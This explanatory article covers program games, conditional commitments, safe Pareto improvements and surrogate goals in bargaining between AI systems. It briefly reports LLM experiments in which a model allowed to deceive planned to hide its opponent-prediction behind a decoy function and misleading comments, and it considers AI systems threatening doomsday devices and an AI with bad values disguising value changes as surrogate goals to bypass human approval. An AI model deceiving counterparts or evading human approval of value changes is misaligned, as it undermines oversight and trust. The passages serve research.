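These programs all produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Tennenholtz proved a much broader result. A player's punishment level is the most they can get when everyone else tries to hold their payoff down, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz's folk theorem states that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by each choosing a strategy, possibly a random one, and nobody gets less than their punishment level. Unlike the folk theorem for repeated games, it applies to players who meet only once.

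The proof for two players extends the copy-matching program.

1. Choose any outcome that meets the two conditions.
2. Write a program with two instructions. If the other program has the same text, play the right part in the chosen outcome. If it doesn't, play whatever holds the other player to their punishment level.
3. If both players submit this program, they get the chosen outcome.
4. A player who submits anything else gets no more than their punishment level, which is no better.

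Conversely, no equilibrium can give either player less than the punishment level, because a player can always secure that much with a program that ignores its opponent.

These equilibria rely on copy-matching, so they are as fragile as the original one. Simulation is less fragile, and Cooper and colleagues show that with shared random numbers it can produce any achievable payoffs strictly above the punishment levels. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't produce all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

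In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar result for commitments that depend on each other but needn't be programs. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Bastianello and Ismail use a simpler version, in which each player submits a rule that gives a move for every move the other might make, such as "I go on holiday if you go, and stay at home if you stay". If exactly one pair of moves fits both rules, the players make those moves. If several fit, they make the pair that is best for both. If there is no such pair, they are in disagreement, and Bastianello and Ismail assume that both get the worst payoff in the game.

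With two players, any pair of moves that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone can be an equilibrium. The proof again uses rules that punish anyone who departs from the plan. With four or more players, every outcome can be an equilibrium, even one that is terrible for everybody, because the rules can make any departure cause a disagreement.

### Three divisions of 100

In the 60/40 bargaining game, two demands for 60 leave both players with nothing. A player can always secure 40 by demanding 40, and the other can hold them to 40 by demanding 60. The punishment level is therefore 40 for each, and 60/40, 50/50 and 40/60 all satisfy the folk theorem's condition. So does everything in between, because B can demand 60 some of the time while A always demands 40.

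Here are rules of Bastianello and Ismail's kind that enforce each of the three divisions:

| Division (A/B) | A's rule | B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **60/40** | Always demand 60 | Demand 40 if A demands 60, and 60 if A demands 40 |
| **50/50** | Demand the same as B | Demand the same as A |
| **40/60** | Demand 40 if B demands 60, and 60 if B demands 40 | Always demand 60 |

Neither player can gain by departing from any row. In the middle row, A can't get 60 by demanding it, because B's rule would then make B demand 60 too, and both would get nothing. This improves on Chicken without conditional commitments, where an agreement to demand 40 each would fail because either driver could gain by demanding 60.

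But the players first have to choose the same row. If A submits the rule for 60/40 and B submits the rule for 50/50, both demand 60 and get nothing. They also get nothing if A submits the rule for 50/50 and B generously submits the rule for 60/40, which is meant to give A more. A's rule matches B's demand and B's rule makes the opposite demand to A's, so no pair of demands fits both rules. All six mismatches in the table leave both players with nothing, and players who each picked a row at random would mismatch two times in three.

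Reading each other's code therefore lets the players enforce any of these agreements, but it doesn't help them choose one. They no longer have to commit to a demand blindly, but they can still end up with incompatible rules if each commits to a rule without knowing the other's.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems suggests a way for two players to narrow the choice. Each commits to carry out a threat only if the other won't agree to a particular split, and picks a split that gives both more than they expect from the original game. In the 60/40 game, each expects 48 in the equilibrium where both randomize, so any split that gives each more than 48 qualifies. The agenda recommends choosing among these splits with a rule like the Nash bargaining solution, but warns that the method fails if the players use different rules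 or estimate the payoffs differently.

A program could accept all three divisions and leave the choice to its opponent, but an opponent who expects this will insist on 60. Players can also use renegotiation programs, which add a fallback for when their first demands clash.

### When being readable does harm

All of this requires players to reveal their code and to act on the code they reveal. The Effective Altruism Foundation imagines two robots that play by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the other will press the button its program chooses. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

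Reading another program's code can have bad effects even when the code is genuine. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games where one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do.

In one example where simulation helps, Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and the company share equally. If it defects, the company takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in the bank because she expects to lose it if she hands it over. With simulation, she can pay $7,000 to find out what the AI will do. In the better of two kinds of equilibrium, the company makes the AI defect 7% of the time, while Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, she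 gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

When simulation becomes cheaper, the company becomes more honest. At $1,000 per simulation, it would defect only 1% of the time. Alice doesn't simulate more often, though, because she checks just often enough to make the company indifferent between honesty and theft, and that frequency doesn't depend on what checking costs her.

In another example, simulation harms both sides. Two people can start a business that will earn each of them 100. The second would keep her share in an account with a four-letter password, and the first could try to guess the password. A correct guess would raise his payoff to 200 and leave her with −10, but a wrong one would send him to prison, a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, he won't try. But if he can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to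 start the business, so neither earns the 100.

Simulation can also hurt only the player who does it, just as B gets 40 in the 60/40 game if A knows that B will look at A's demand first. Kovařík and colleagues show that in games like Chicken, paying a player to simulate removes the equilibrium that favours that player.

Their model covers threats only partly, though, because they assume that a player who simulates always makes the best reply to what it finds. Such a player can't commit to punishing a demand for 60. In Tennenholtz's games, both programs read each other and can punish. B could then insist on an equal split, but would risk a clash if A's program insists on 60.

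### Revealing a secret on condition

The password is dangerous because simulation reveals everything. Players may want to show how they will bargain while keeping other facts private, but secrecy can also cause conflict. Economists usually explain costly fights between rational parties by saying either that the parties can't commit to a settlement or that they have private information and reasons to hide or misrepresent it. Program games address the commitment problem.

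The second can remain even when every commitment is reliable. Suppose A and B might fight over 100, and fighting costs each of them 10. A is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and only A knows which. A strong A expects 70 from fighting and a weak A expects 30. If B offers 70, A always accepts and B keeps 30. If B offers 30, a weak A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and B expects 10. B's average from offering 30 is therefore 40, so B offers 30, and they fight whenever A is strong.

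If a strong A could prove its strength, A and B could settle at 80 for A and 20 for B, which is 10 more for each than fighting. But if the proof also showed B where A's defences are weak, A's chance of winning would fall to 50% and it would expect only 40 from fighting. B could then offer A less than the 70 it expected from fighting before, so A withholds the proof.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, propose commitments that reveal private information only under certain conditions. In the example, A's program would prove A's strength only to a program committed to accepting 80/20 and to using the information for nothing else. B has a reason to submit such a program because it gets 20 instead of 10 if A is strong. A would not need this condition to disclose its strength safely if it could prove it without exposing its defences.

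DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these commitments. They give conditions under which the outcome is efficient ex post, meaning that once all the private facts are known, no other outcome would be better for everyone. They also show how to write such commitments as programs that form an approximate equilibrium. The players need some way to prove that what they reveal is true, but they don't need a mediator to hold their secrets. The folk theorem allows many possible settlements, as in the 60/40 game.

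### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people who studied program games mostly proved theorems about programs they had written themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) instead had large language models read and write the programs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models could read a program's code and predict what it would do. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a given strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time after they removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a random string. The models did worse on strategies that used random numbers.

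This accuracy would be enough to support cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, at least if mistakes were random. In their experiments, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose an opponent reads a program correctly with probability *a*, cooperates if it expects cooperation, and defects otherwise. A cooperative program averages 3*a* and a defecting program averages 5 − 4*a*, so cooperating is better if *a* is above 5/7, or about 71%. But an opponent who wants to defect can write code that is hard to read, and the people who wrote the library had no reason to do that. The test also didn't require the models to predict a program that was reading another program.

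In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner made ten runs of ten stages each. At every stage, the model described a strategy in words and turned it into a program, which then played ten rounds. Before writing, the model could see the opponent's previous program and the results so far. During play, the program could also read the opponent's current program.

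The players had one of three sets of instructions. Some had to maximize their score, some had to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception, and some were allowed to mislead their opponents. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

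All three kinds of player generally did best against cooperative opponents. The other two kinds took only moderate advantage of the cooperative players, and players allowed to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. In one Coin Game, a player allowed to deceive planned to calculate its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program did the calculation but left out the decoy and the misleading comments.

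The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and most became variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat needs repeated rounds but no access to code. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether language models would cooperate in a single round, where a program has no earlier moves to learn from and must rely on reading its opponent's code.

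Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if the more successful kinds of player became more common. In the Coin Game, the players that simply maximized their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative players and of deceptive players were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. These are equilibria only among the three sets of instructions, and a program that none of the players wrote might still beat them.

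A smaller experiment tested something closer to the copy-matching program. DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were meant to cooperate with similar programs, without coordinating on the text. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This is encouraging, because an extra space makes the original program fail to recognize a copy. However, the instructions also suggested cooperating at the start and playing tit for tat when the code was hard to judge, so it is unclear how much the programs' similarity contributed.

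In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a language model repeatedly rewrite one player's program as the best response to the other's current code. They report that this method solves several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. Bargaining would be a harder test, because the best response to a program that always demands 60 is one that demands 40, and the result could depend on whose program the model rewrote first.

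## Keeping the same demands while making conflict less costly

Two players who can read each other's programs may still both insist on 60. They could keep these demands but agree in advance to make a clash less harmful. Such an agreement can be a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), which leaves every party at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. It is "safe" because the parties don't have to guess how they would otherwise have bargained.

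### An invasion without soldiers

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can either raise an army or send only its leader. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
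|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade one without, so both will raise armies. That leaves the four cells in the top left, which form a game of Chicken where the crash is a war.

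Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own. The parliaments don't know how the representatives will play, or even how likely a war is, but they can change the instructions together. Each tells its representative to choose only between the two options without an army, and to treat the outcome where both demand the desert as worth −3, although it is really worth 1 to each country.

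The representatives now face the original game of Chicken with new labels, so they should play it the same way. Whenever they would have gone to war, both leaders now demand the desert, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries get the same payoffs as before. In the equilibrium where both sides randomize, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so without the new instructions war would break out one time in 16. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

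The representatives must act as if a clash is worth −3. If they used the true payoff of 1, both would always demand the desert, because without armies demanding it is better whatever the other side does. Each country would then get 1 for certain, and a country that would have got 2 by standing firm would be worse off.

Each country tells its representative to follow the new instructions only if the other country gives matching ones, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army, which leaves the other country with at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can reach any SPI of this kind in a program equilibrium, as long as the original way of playing gives each of them at least their punishment level.

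The argument needs two assumptions about the representatives. They must ignore any option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and they must play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because labels can affect which options stand out. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention Schelling's focal points, which are options people coordinate on because they stand out. A representative might also be more willing to risk an outcome that a contract merely scores as −3 than to risk a war.

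### When one side changes its instructions

Some games have an SPI that requires only one player to give its agent new instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource, and each chooses between two projects. The first robot always gains by stealing the resource, so the second guards it, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and have it rank the projects as it would if it were stealing. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource.

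| Projects chosen by robots 1 and 2 | Payoffs with theft and guarding | Payoffs with neither |
|---|---|---|
| **1 and 1** | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| **1 and 2** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **2 and 1** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **2 and 2** | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Both owners gain in every row. But if only the first owner can commit, she could instead order her robot to work honestly on project 2, and the second robot's best reply would give her 5 for certain. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the second owner may resist this, either because he has committed to resisting tricks that leave him worse off or because he wants a reputation for resisting them. He has much less reason to resist a change that can't hurt him.

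### Threats against something harmless

An agent can also use this idea against blackmail by adopting a surrogate goal, something it didn't care about before. If the agent cares enough about the surrogate, people who want to threaten the agent will target the surrogate instead of what it originally valued. Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

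Suppose a blackmailer demands 100 and threatens a harm of 1,000, which would cost him 10 to carry out. His victim pays 80% of the time. He averages 78 from the threat, and she loses an average of 80 in payments and 200 in harm. Now suppose she comes to hate anyone smashing a particular glass marble as much as she hates the original harm, and smashing it would cost him only 9. If she pays just as often to save the marble, he averages 78.20 by threatening it, so he prefers that threat. By her original values, she loses an average of only 80.

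This works only if she gives in about as often as before. If she paid less than 79.8% of the time to save the marble, the blackmailer would do better to return to the original threat. If she paid more often, she would lose more money. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni calls the required policy "concession-equivalent" and suggests allowing the blackmailer a slightly cheaper threat, to compensate him for the risk that she doesn't care about the marble. She doesn't need to change her feelings if she can commit to responding as though she had, but he then has to believe the commitment.

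A surrogate goal also helps people who always refuse blackmail. In the earlier example, a blackmailer whose predictions were right 95% of the time still threatened one refuser in twenty, and each of them lost 1,000. If he threatens the marble instead, they can keep refusing and lose only a marble.

### Renegotiating after a clash

Players in a program game can reduce the cost of a clash without giving anyone new goals. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, add a fallback to whatever program a player would otherwise have submitted:

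```
Input: the other player's program
if the other program can also renegotiate:
    work out what the two original programs would do
    if both players propose the same improvement on that:
        play this player's part in the improvement
    otherwise:
        play the original move
otherwise:
    run the original program
```

In the Center's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep these demands and add an instruction that, if the demands clash, each will try to seize control without using the device. They could also agree to simulate a war and abide by the result. Both would do at least as well as in the real conflict, without having to demand less.

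However, both programs have to propose the same improvement. After a clash in the 60/40 game, A might propose 60 for A and 40 for B, while B proposes the reverse. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it closely resembles the players' original bargaining problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by having each program list all the outcomes it would accept. If the two lists overlap, an agreed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. For example, A could accept any outcome that gives B exactly 40 and A anything from 40 to 60. B's list would be the reverse. The only outcome on both lists is 40 each, which the players could reach by giving away the remaining 20. But if B's list turned out to also include 60 for A and 40 for B, A could still get 60.

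If A added an equal split to its list instead of throwing away 20, a B willing to accept 60/40 would have a reason to refuse 60/40 and hold out for 50. If A's list never gives B more than the 40 that B would get by giving in, B gains nothing by holding out.

The lists also have to depend on the other player's program. Suppose one possible opponent would have accepted an outcome that gives A 45 and itself 30. If A always included 40/40 in its list, the rule might select that instead, and A would lose 5. A should include 40/40 only against programs that would otherwise leave it with less than 40.

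### The least that anyone has to accept

With these lists, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player can secure at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one that no other outcome improves on for everybody. In the 60/40 game this is 40, which is what a player gets by fully conceding to the other's demand. The theorem assumes only that each player chooses the best program given its own beliefs, which may be wrong, so it covers players who are both overconfident. If each expects the other to ask for 40, both demand 60, and the fallback gives them 40 each instead of nothing.

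The theorem does restrict those beliefs in two ways:

- **No punishment for renegotiating.** Each player is certain that a program that won't renegotiate will treat a player with a fallback exactly as it would have treated that player without one.
- **No punishment for a longer list.** Each player is certain that if it adds the modest outcomes described above, the other side won't respond by withdrawing outcomes that the player wanted.

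It also assumes that a player who expects the same payoff with or without a fallback will include one. The rule for choosing from the overlap must also ensure that adding outcomes that are better for both players never produces a result that is worse for either.

Certainty that opponents will keep their original demands is a strong requirement, but a fallback can be worthwhile without it. Suppose that most opponents have a fallback of their own and keep their original demands, while the rest have none and demand 60 from anyone who has one. Against the first kind, a fallback raises A's average payoff in the original equilibrium by 1.6. Against the second kind, A gets nothing when it demands 60, which it does one time in five, and gets 40 otherwise. The fallback therefore lowers its average from 48 to 32, a loss of 16. Adding a fallback is worthwhile if fewer than one opponent in eleven is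 of the second kind.

DiGiovanni and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that there is little reason to treat a renegotiating program differently when it doesn't treat you differently. The Center now sees two possible weaknesses in the belief assumptions. First, an opponent might react to a crude fact, such as whether A uses SPIs, because it fears that looking more closely would make it exploitable. Second, in the published algorithm, A offers the fallback of 40 even to opponents who have bargained harder because of that offer, so they have little to lose by doing so. The Center thinks the offer could easily be made conditional, but has yet to confirm this formally.

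The guarantee of 40 can't be raised much under the same assumptions. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that even if the players renegotiate for many rounds and improve the outcome every time, both may finish barely above 40. This happens if each expects the other to concede nearly everything in the last round and so offers very little itself.

### When the players expect the cushion

In the 60/40 game, the players know about the fallback before they choose their demands. A clash now gives each of them 40 instead of nothing.

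| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 40, 40 | 60, 40 |
| **A demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If both players keep their original strategies, they still clash 4% of the time. The fallback raises each side's expected payoff by 4% of 40, or 1.6, from 48 to 49.6.

But a player who expects the fallback has no reason to keep the original strategy. Against an opponent who demands 60, A gets 40 whatever it demands. Against one who demands 40, A gets 60 by demanding 60 and only 50 by demanding 40. So demanding 60 is never worse and may be better. If both players reason this way, they always clash and get 40 each, which is 8 less than their expected payoff when a clash left them with nothing.

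The earlier example of less destructive punishment, where a clash paid 20 each, had the same effect on a smaller scale. Any cushion in this game lowers the players' expectations if they adjust to it fully:

| Payoff to each from a clash | Average if demands stay the same | Chance of demanding 60 after adjusting | Average after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 20% | 48 |
| 20 | 48.8 | 33% | 46.7 |
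| 30 | 49.2 | 50% | 45 |
| 40 | 49.6 | 100% | 40 |

Insurers have the same problem when people insured against fire become careless with matches. An opponent who foresees this problem may refuse to take part in an SPI, so the Center looks for conditions on a player's demands that would reassure the other side, and it has two candidates.

Under participation independence, a player makes the same demand as it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand as if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. A player can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose A expects B to have a fallback and therefore writes a program that demands 60 whether or not B takes part. A's demand is then participation-independent. But if A had known that B would have no fallback, A would have demanded 60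 only a fifth of the time, so its demand is not foreknowledge-independent.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' conditions ensure only participation independence. Players choose programs without seeing each other's, and a renegotiating program makes its original demand whether or not the other program renegotiates. The assumptions about punishment concern how a program reacts to a fallback, and don't restrict the demand its owner wrote into it. The theorem's conditions can all hold, along with its guarantee, when both players demand 60 and get 40. The theorem compares a program with the same program plus a fallback, so it doesn't show that players with fallbacks do better than they would have if nobody had thought of fallbacks.

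The fallback can still help. If players would otherwise clash more than one time in five, getting 40 each is better than their average without the fallback, even if having it leads them to always demand 60. The risk is greatest for players who would seldom have clashed without it.

The Center isn't sure whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, and says the argument for it is less clear. But the condition protects the parties if the SPI isn't carried out. Suppose A always demands 60 because it expects the SPI to make conflict less harmful, but B doesn't take part and still demands 60 a fifth of the time. Clashes rise from 4% to 20%, and B's average payoff falls from 48 to 32. If A had chosen its demand as though there would be no SPI, B would still expect 48.

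B would struggle to check that A had done this, because B would have to know what A would have demanded in a situation that never arose. Even participation independence requires B to verify how A's program would have treated a different opponent. In an idealized program game, B can do that by reading the program, but perhaps not elsewhere. The Center hopes that surrogate goals can avoid some of this difficulty, since B might need to verify only that A's representative has the new goal and the authority to bargain.

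### The goal before the demand

This probably works only if the representative receives its surrogate goal before anyone chooses a demand. Suppose A builds a representative that values the cushioned clash at 0, like the original clash, instead of the 40 it really pays. If the representative chooses the demand, it sees the original 60/40 game and demands 60 a fifth of the time. But if A chooses the demand first, A knows that a clash will really pay 40, so it always demands 60 and the representative inherits that demand.

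This conflicts with the pressure in a commitment race to fix a demand as early as possible. An agent that spends time giving its representative a surrogate goal may find that its opponent has already committed to demanding 60. Smaller decisions can also cause problems. Oesterheld imagines letting an AI manage his resources in 20 years. If he makes riskier choices until then because he knows the AI will have a surrogate goal, he loses some of the protection. To keep all of it, he would have to train the AI and look after his resources as though it would never have a surrogate goal.

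Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the justification for SPIs. An SPI is better than the strategies it starts from, but it may not be better than other strategies the players could adopt. For example, suppose A's original strategy is to demand 60 a fifth of the time, and A now thinks B will demand 60 only one time in ten. A's original strategy is worth 50.8 with the cushion, but always demanding 60 is worth 54 even without one, so A would rather do that than accept an SPI on its original strategy.

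DiGiovanni and colleagues' fallback can improve any program, including this one. If A always demands 60 and also has the fallback, it expects 58. This answers Oesterheld's question for a player deciding whether to add a fallback to a program it has already chosen, but the player can still choose the program with the fallback in mind. One of Oesterheld's ideas is for the agent to adopt its surrogate goal first and only then consider other commitments. That would solve both problems if agents could keep to this order, but an agent in a hurry to commit has a reason to make its other commitments first.

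### Promises that others can check afterwards

It is hard to check what a representative privately values. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study SPIs based on commitments that others can verify afterwards from what the players did. One kind uses a token game, in which the players announce moves that have no effects of their own. For example, two drivers could promise what they will do on the road for every pair of announced moves, then each write a move on paper and reveal it at the same moment. Other commitments depend on how the players would have acted by default. Finding out whether a game has an SPI is easy for some kinds of commitment, but for others it can require a search that quickly becomes impractical as the game grows.

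Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. In their version of Chicken, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose this, because swerving is always better. But the drivers can use the total of 8 to pay for a token game in which no outcome is worse for either of them:

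| Moves | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both go straight** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **First straight, second swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **First swerves, second straight** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver writes "straight" and the second writes "swerve", the second swerves on the road and the first pays 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "straight", they choose at random between crashing and swerving, with odds that give each an expected payoff of −2.

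The drivers can know about this arrangement without becoming more reckless. Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so each driver weighs the options as before. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each still goes straight one time in six, and their average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. By contrast, the cushion in the 60/40 game changes what the players want to demand because it raises only the payoff from a clash.

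Payments can't produce an SPI of this kind in the 60/40 game. This follows from a test that Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove. Every outcome except a clash already divides the whole 100 between the players, so one can gain only if the other loses. If the payoffs of 40, 50 and 60 must all stay the same, rescaling can't change the clash payoff of 0 either.

One of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's proposals gets around this by bringing in an outside buyer. Suppose A and B play the 60/40 game with tokens and sell a contract that pays its holder 100 if both demand 60 in the token game. If that happens, they split the real 100 equally and give it all to the holder, so each still gets nothing from the clash. A buyer who expects a clash 4% of the time will pay up to 4 for the contract. If A and B sell it for 4 and share the money equally, each gets 2 more whatever happens, and their average rises from 48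 to 50. That is the highest average they could both get, and adding 2 to every outcome gives neither of them a reason to change what it demands.

The players have to sell the contract before making any other commitments, since otherwise they could raise its price by committing to aggressive demands. The buyer must also have no influence over the game, and the players shouldn't learn the price until they have played, because they could infer from it how likely the buyer thinks a clash is. Two states on the brink of war might find it hard to meet these conditions, or to convince a buyer that they would pay.

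### How many games have one

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how often these methods work. They generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game, they checked which kinds of commitment could produce an SPI. The last column below counts only games where both players could gain, excluding those where one could gain and the other would be no worse off.

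| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where both can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Giving representatives different payoffs | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with the option of destroying payoffs | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments do far better than anything else, but in most of the games where they work, only one player can gain. A player who gains nothing has no positive reason to agree and might demand something in return. Even when both can gain, they may prefer different SPIs. With payments, this happened in 8.4% of all games, compared with 0.2% when the players could only give their representatives different payoffs.

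These percentages are most useful for comparing the methods with each other. They don't show how often SPIs would be available in real disputes, where payoffs aren't random. Chicken and the Demand Game, for example, each have one outcome that is disastrous for both sides. Sauerberg and Oesterheld got similar results with payoffs drawn from a bell curve. When they used a stronger rule for discarding bad options, the share for token games with payments rose to 51.6%.

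### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that AI systems capable of catastrophic conflict will probably use SPIs without being told to, but it worries that earlier mistakes could rule SPIs out. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is left to ask. This exception would need careful wording, since a system with bad values might describe any change it wanted as a surrogate goal.

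The Center also plans to test current language models for reasoning that could rule out SPIs. Researchers would look for models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, or that fail to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. They would also check whether models can recognize an SPI, whether models reject one because of a plain mistake about the other side's incentives, and whether models are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. The tests would begin with conversations, then move on to negotiations between models that delegate to other models, and then to more realistic simulated conflicts.

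The agenda contains plans and a preliminary example, but no test results. DiGiovanni reports that the models the Center had used were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, but he calls this evidence anecdotal. He expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how well findings about current models will apply to later ones. Simply training models to commit more slowly could also backfire, because adopting an SPI is a commitment, and if a model delays it too long, someone may already have chosen the demands.
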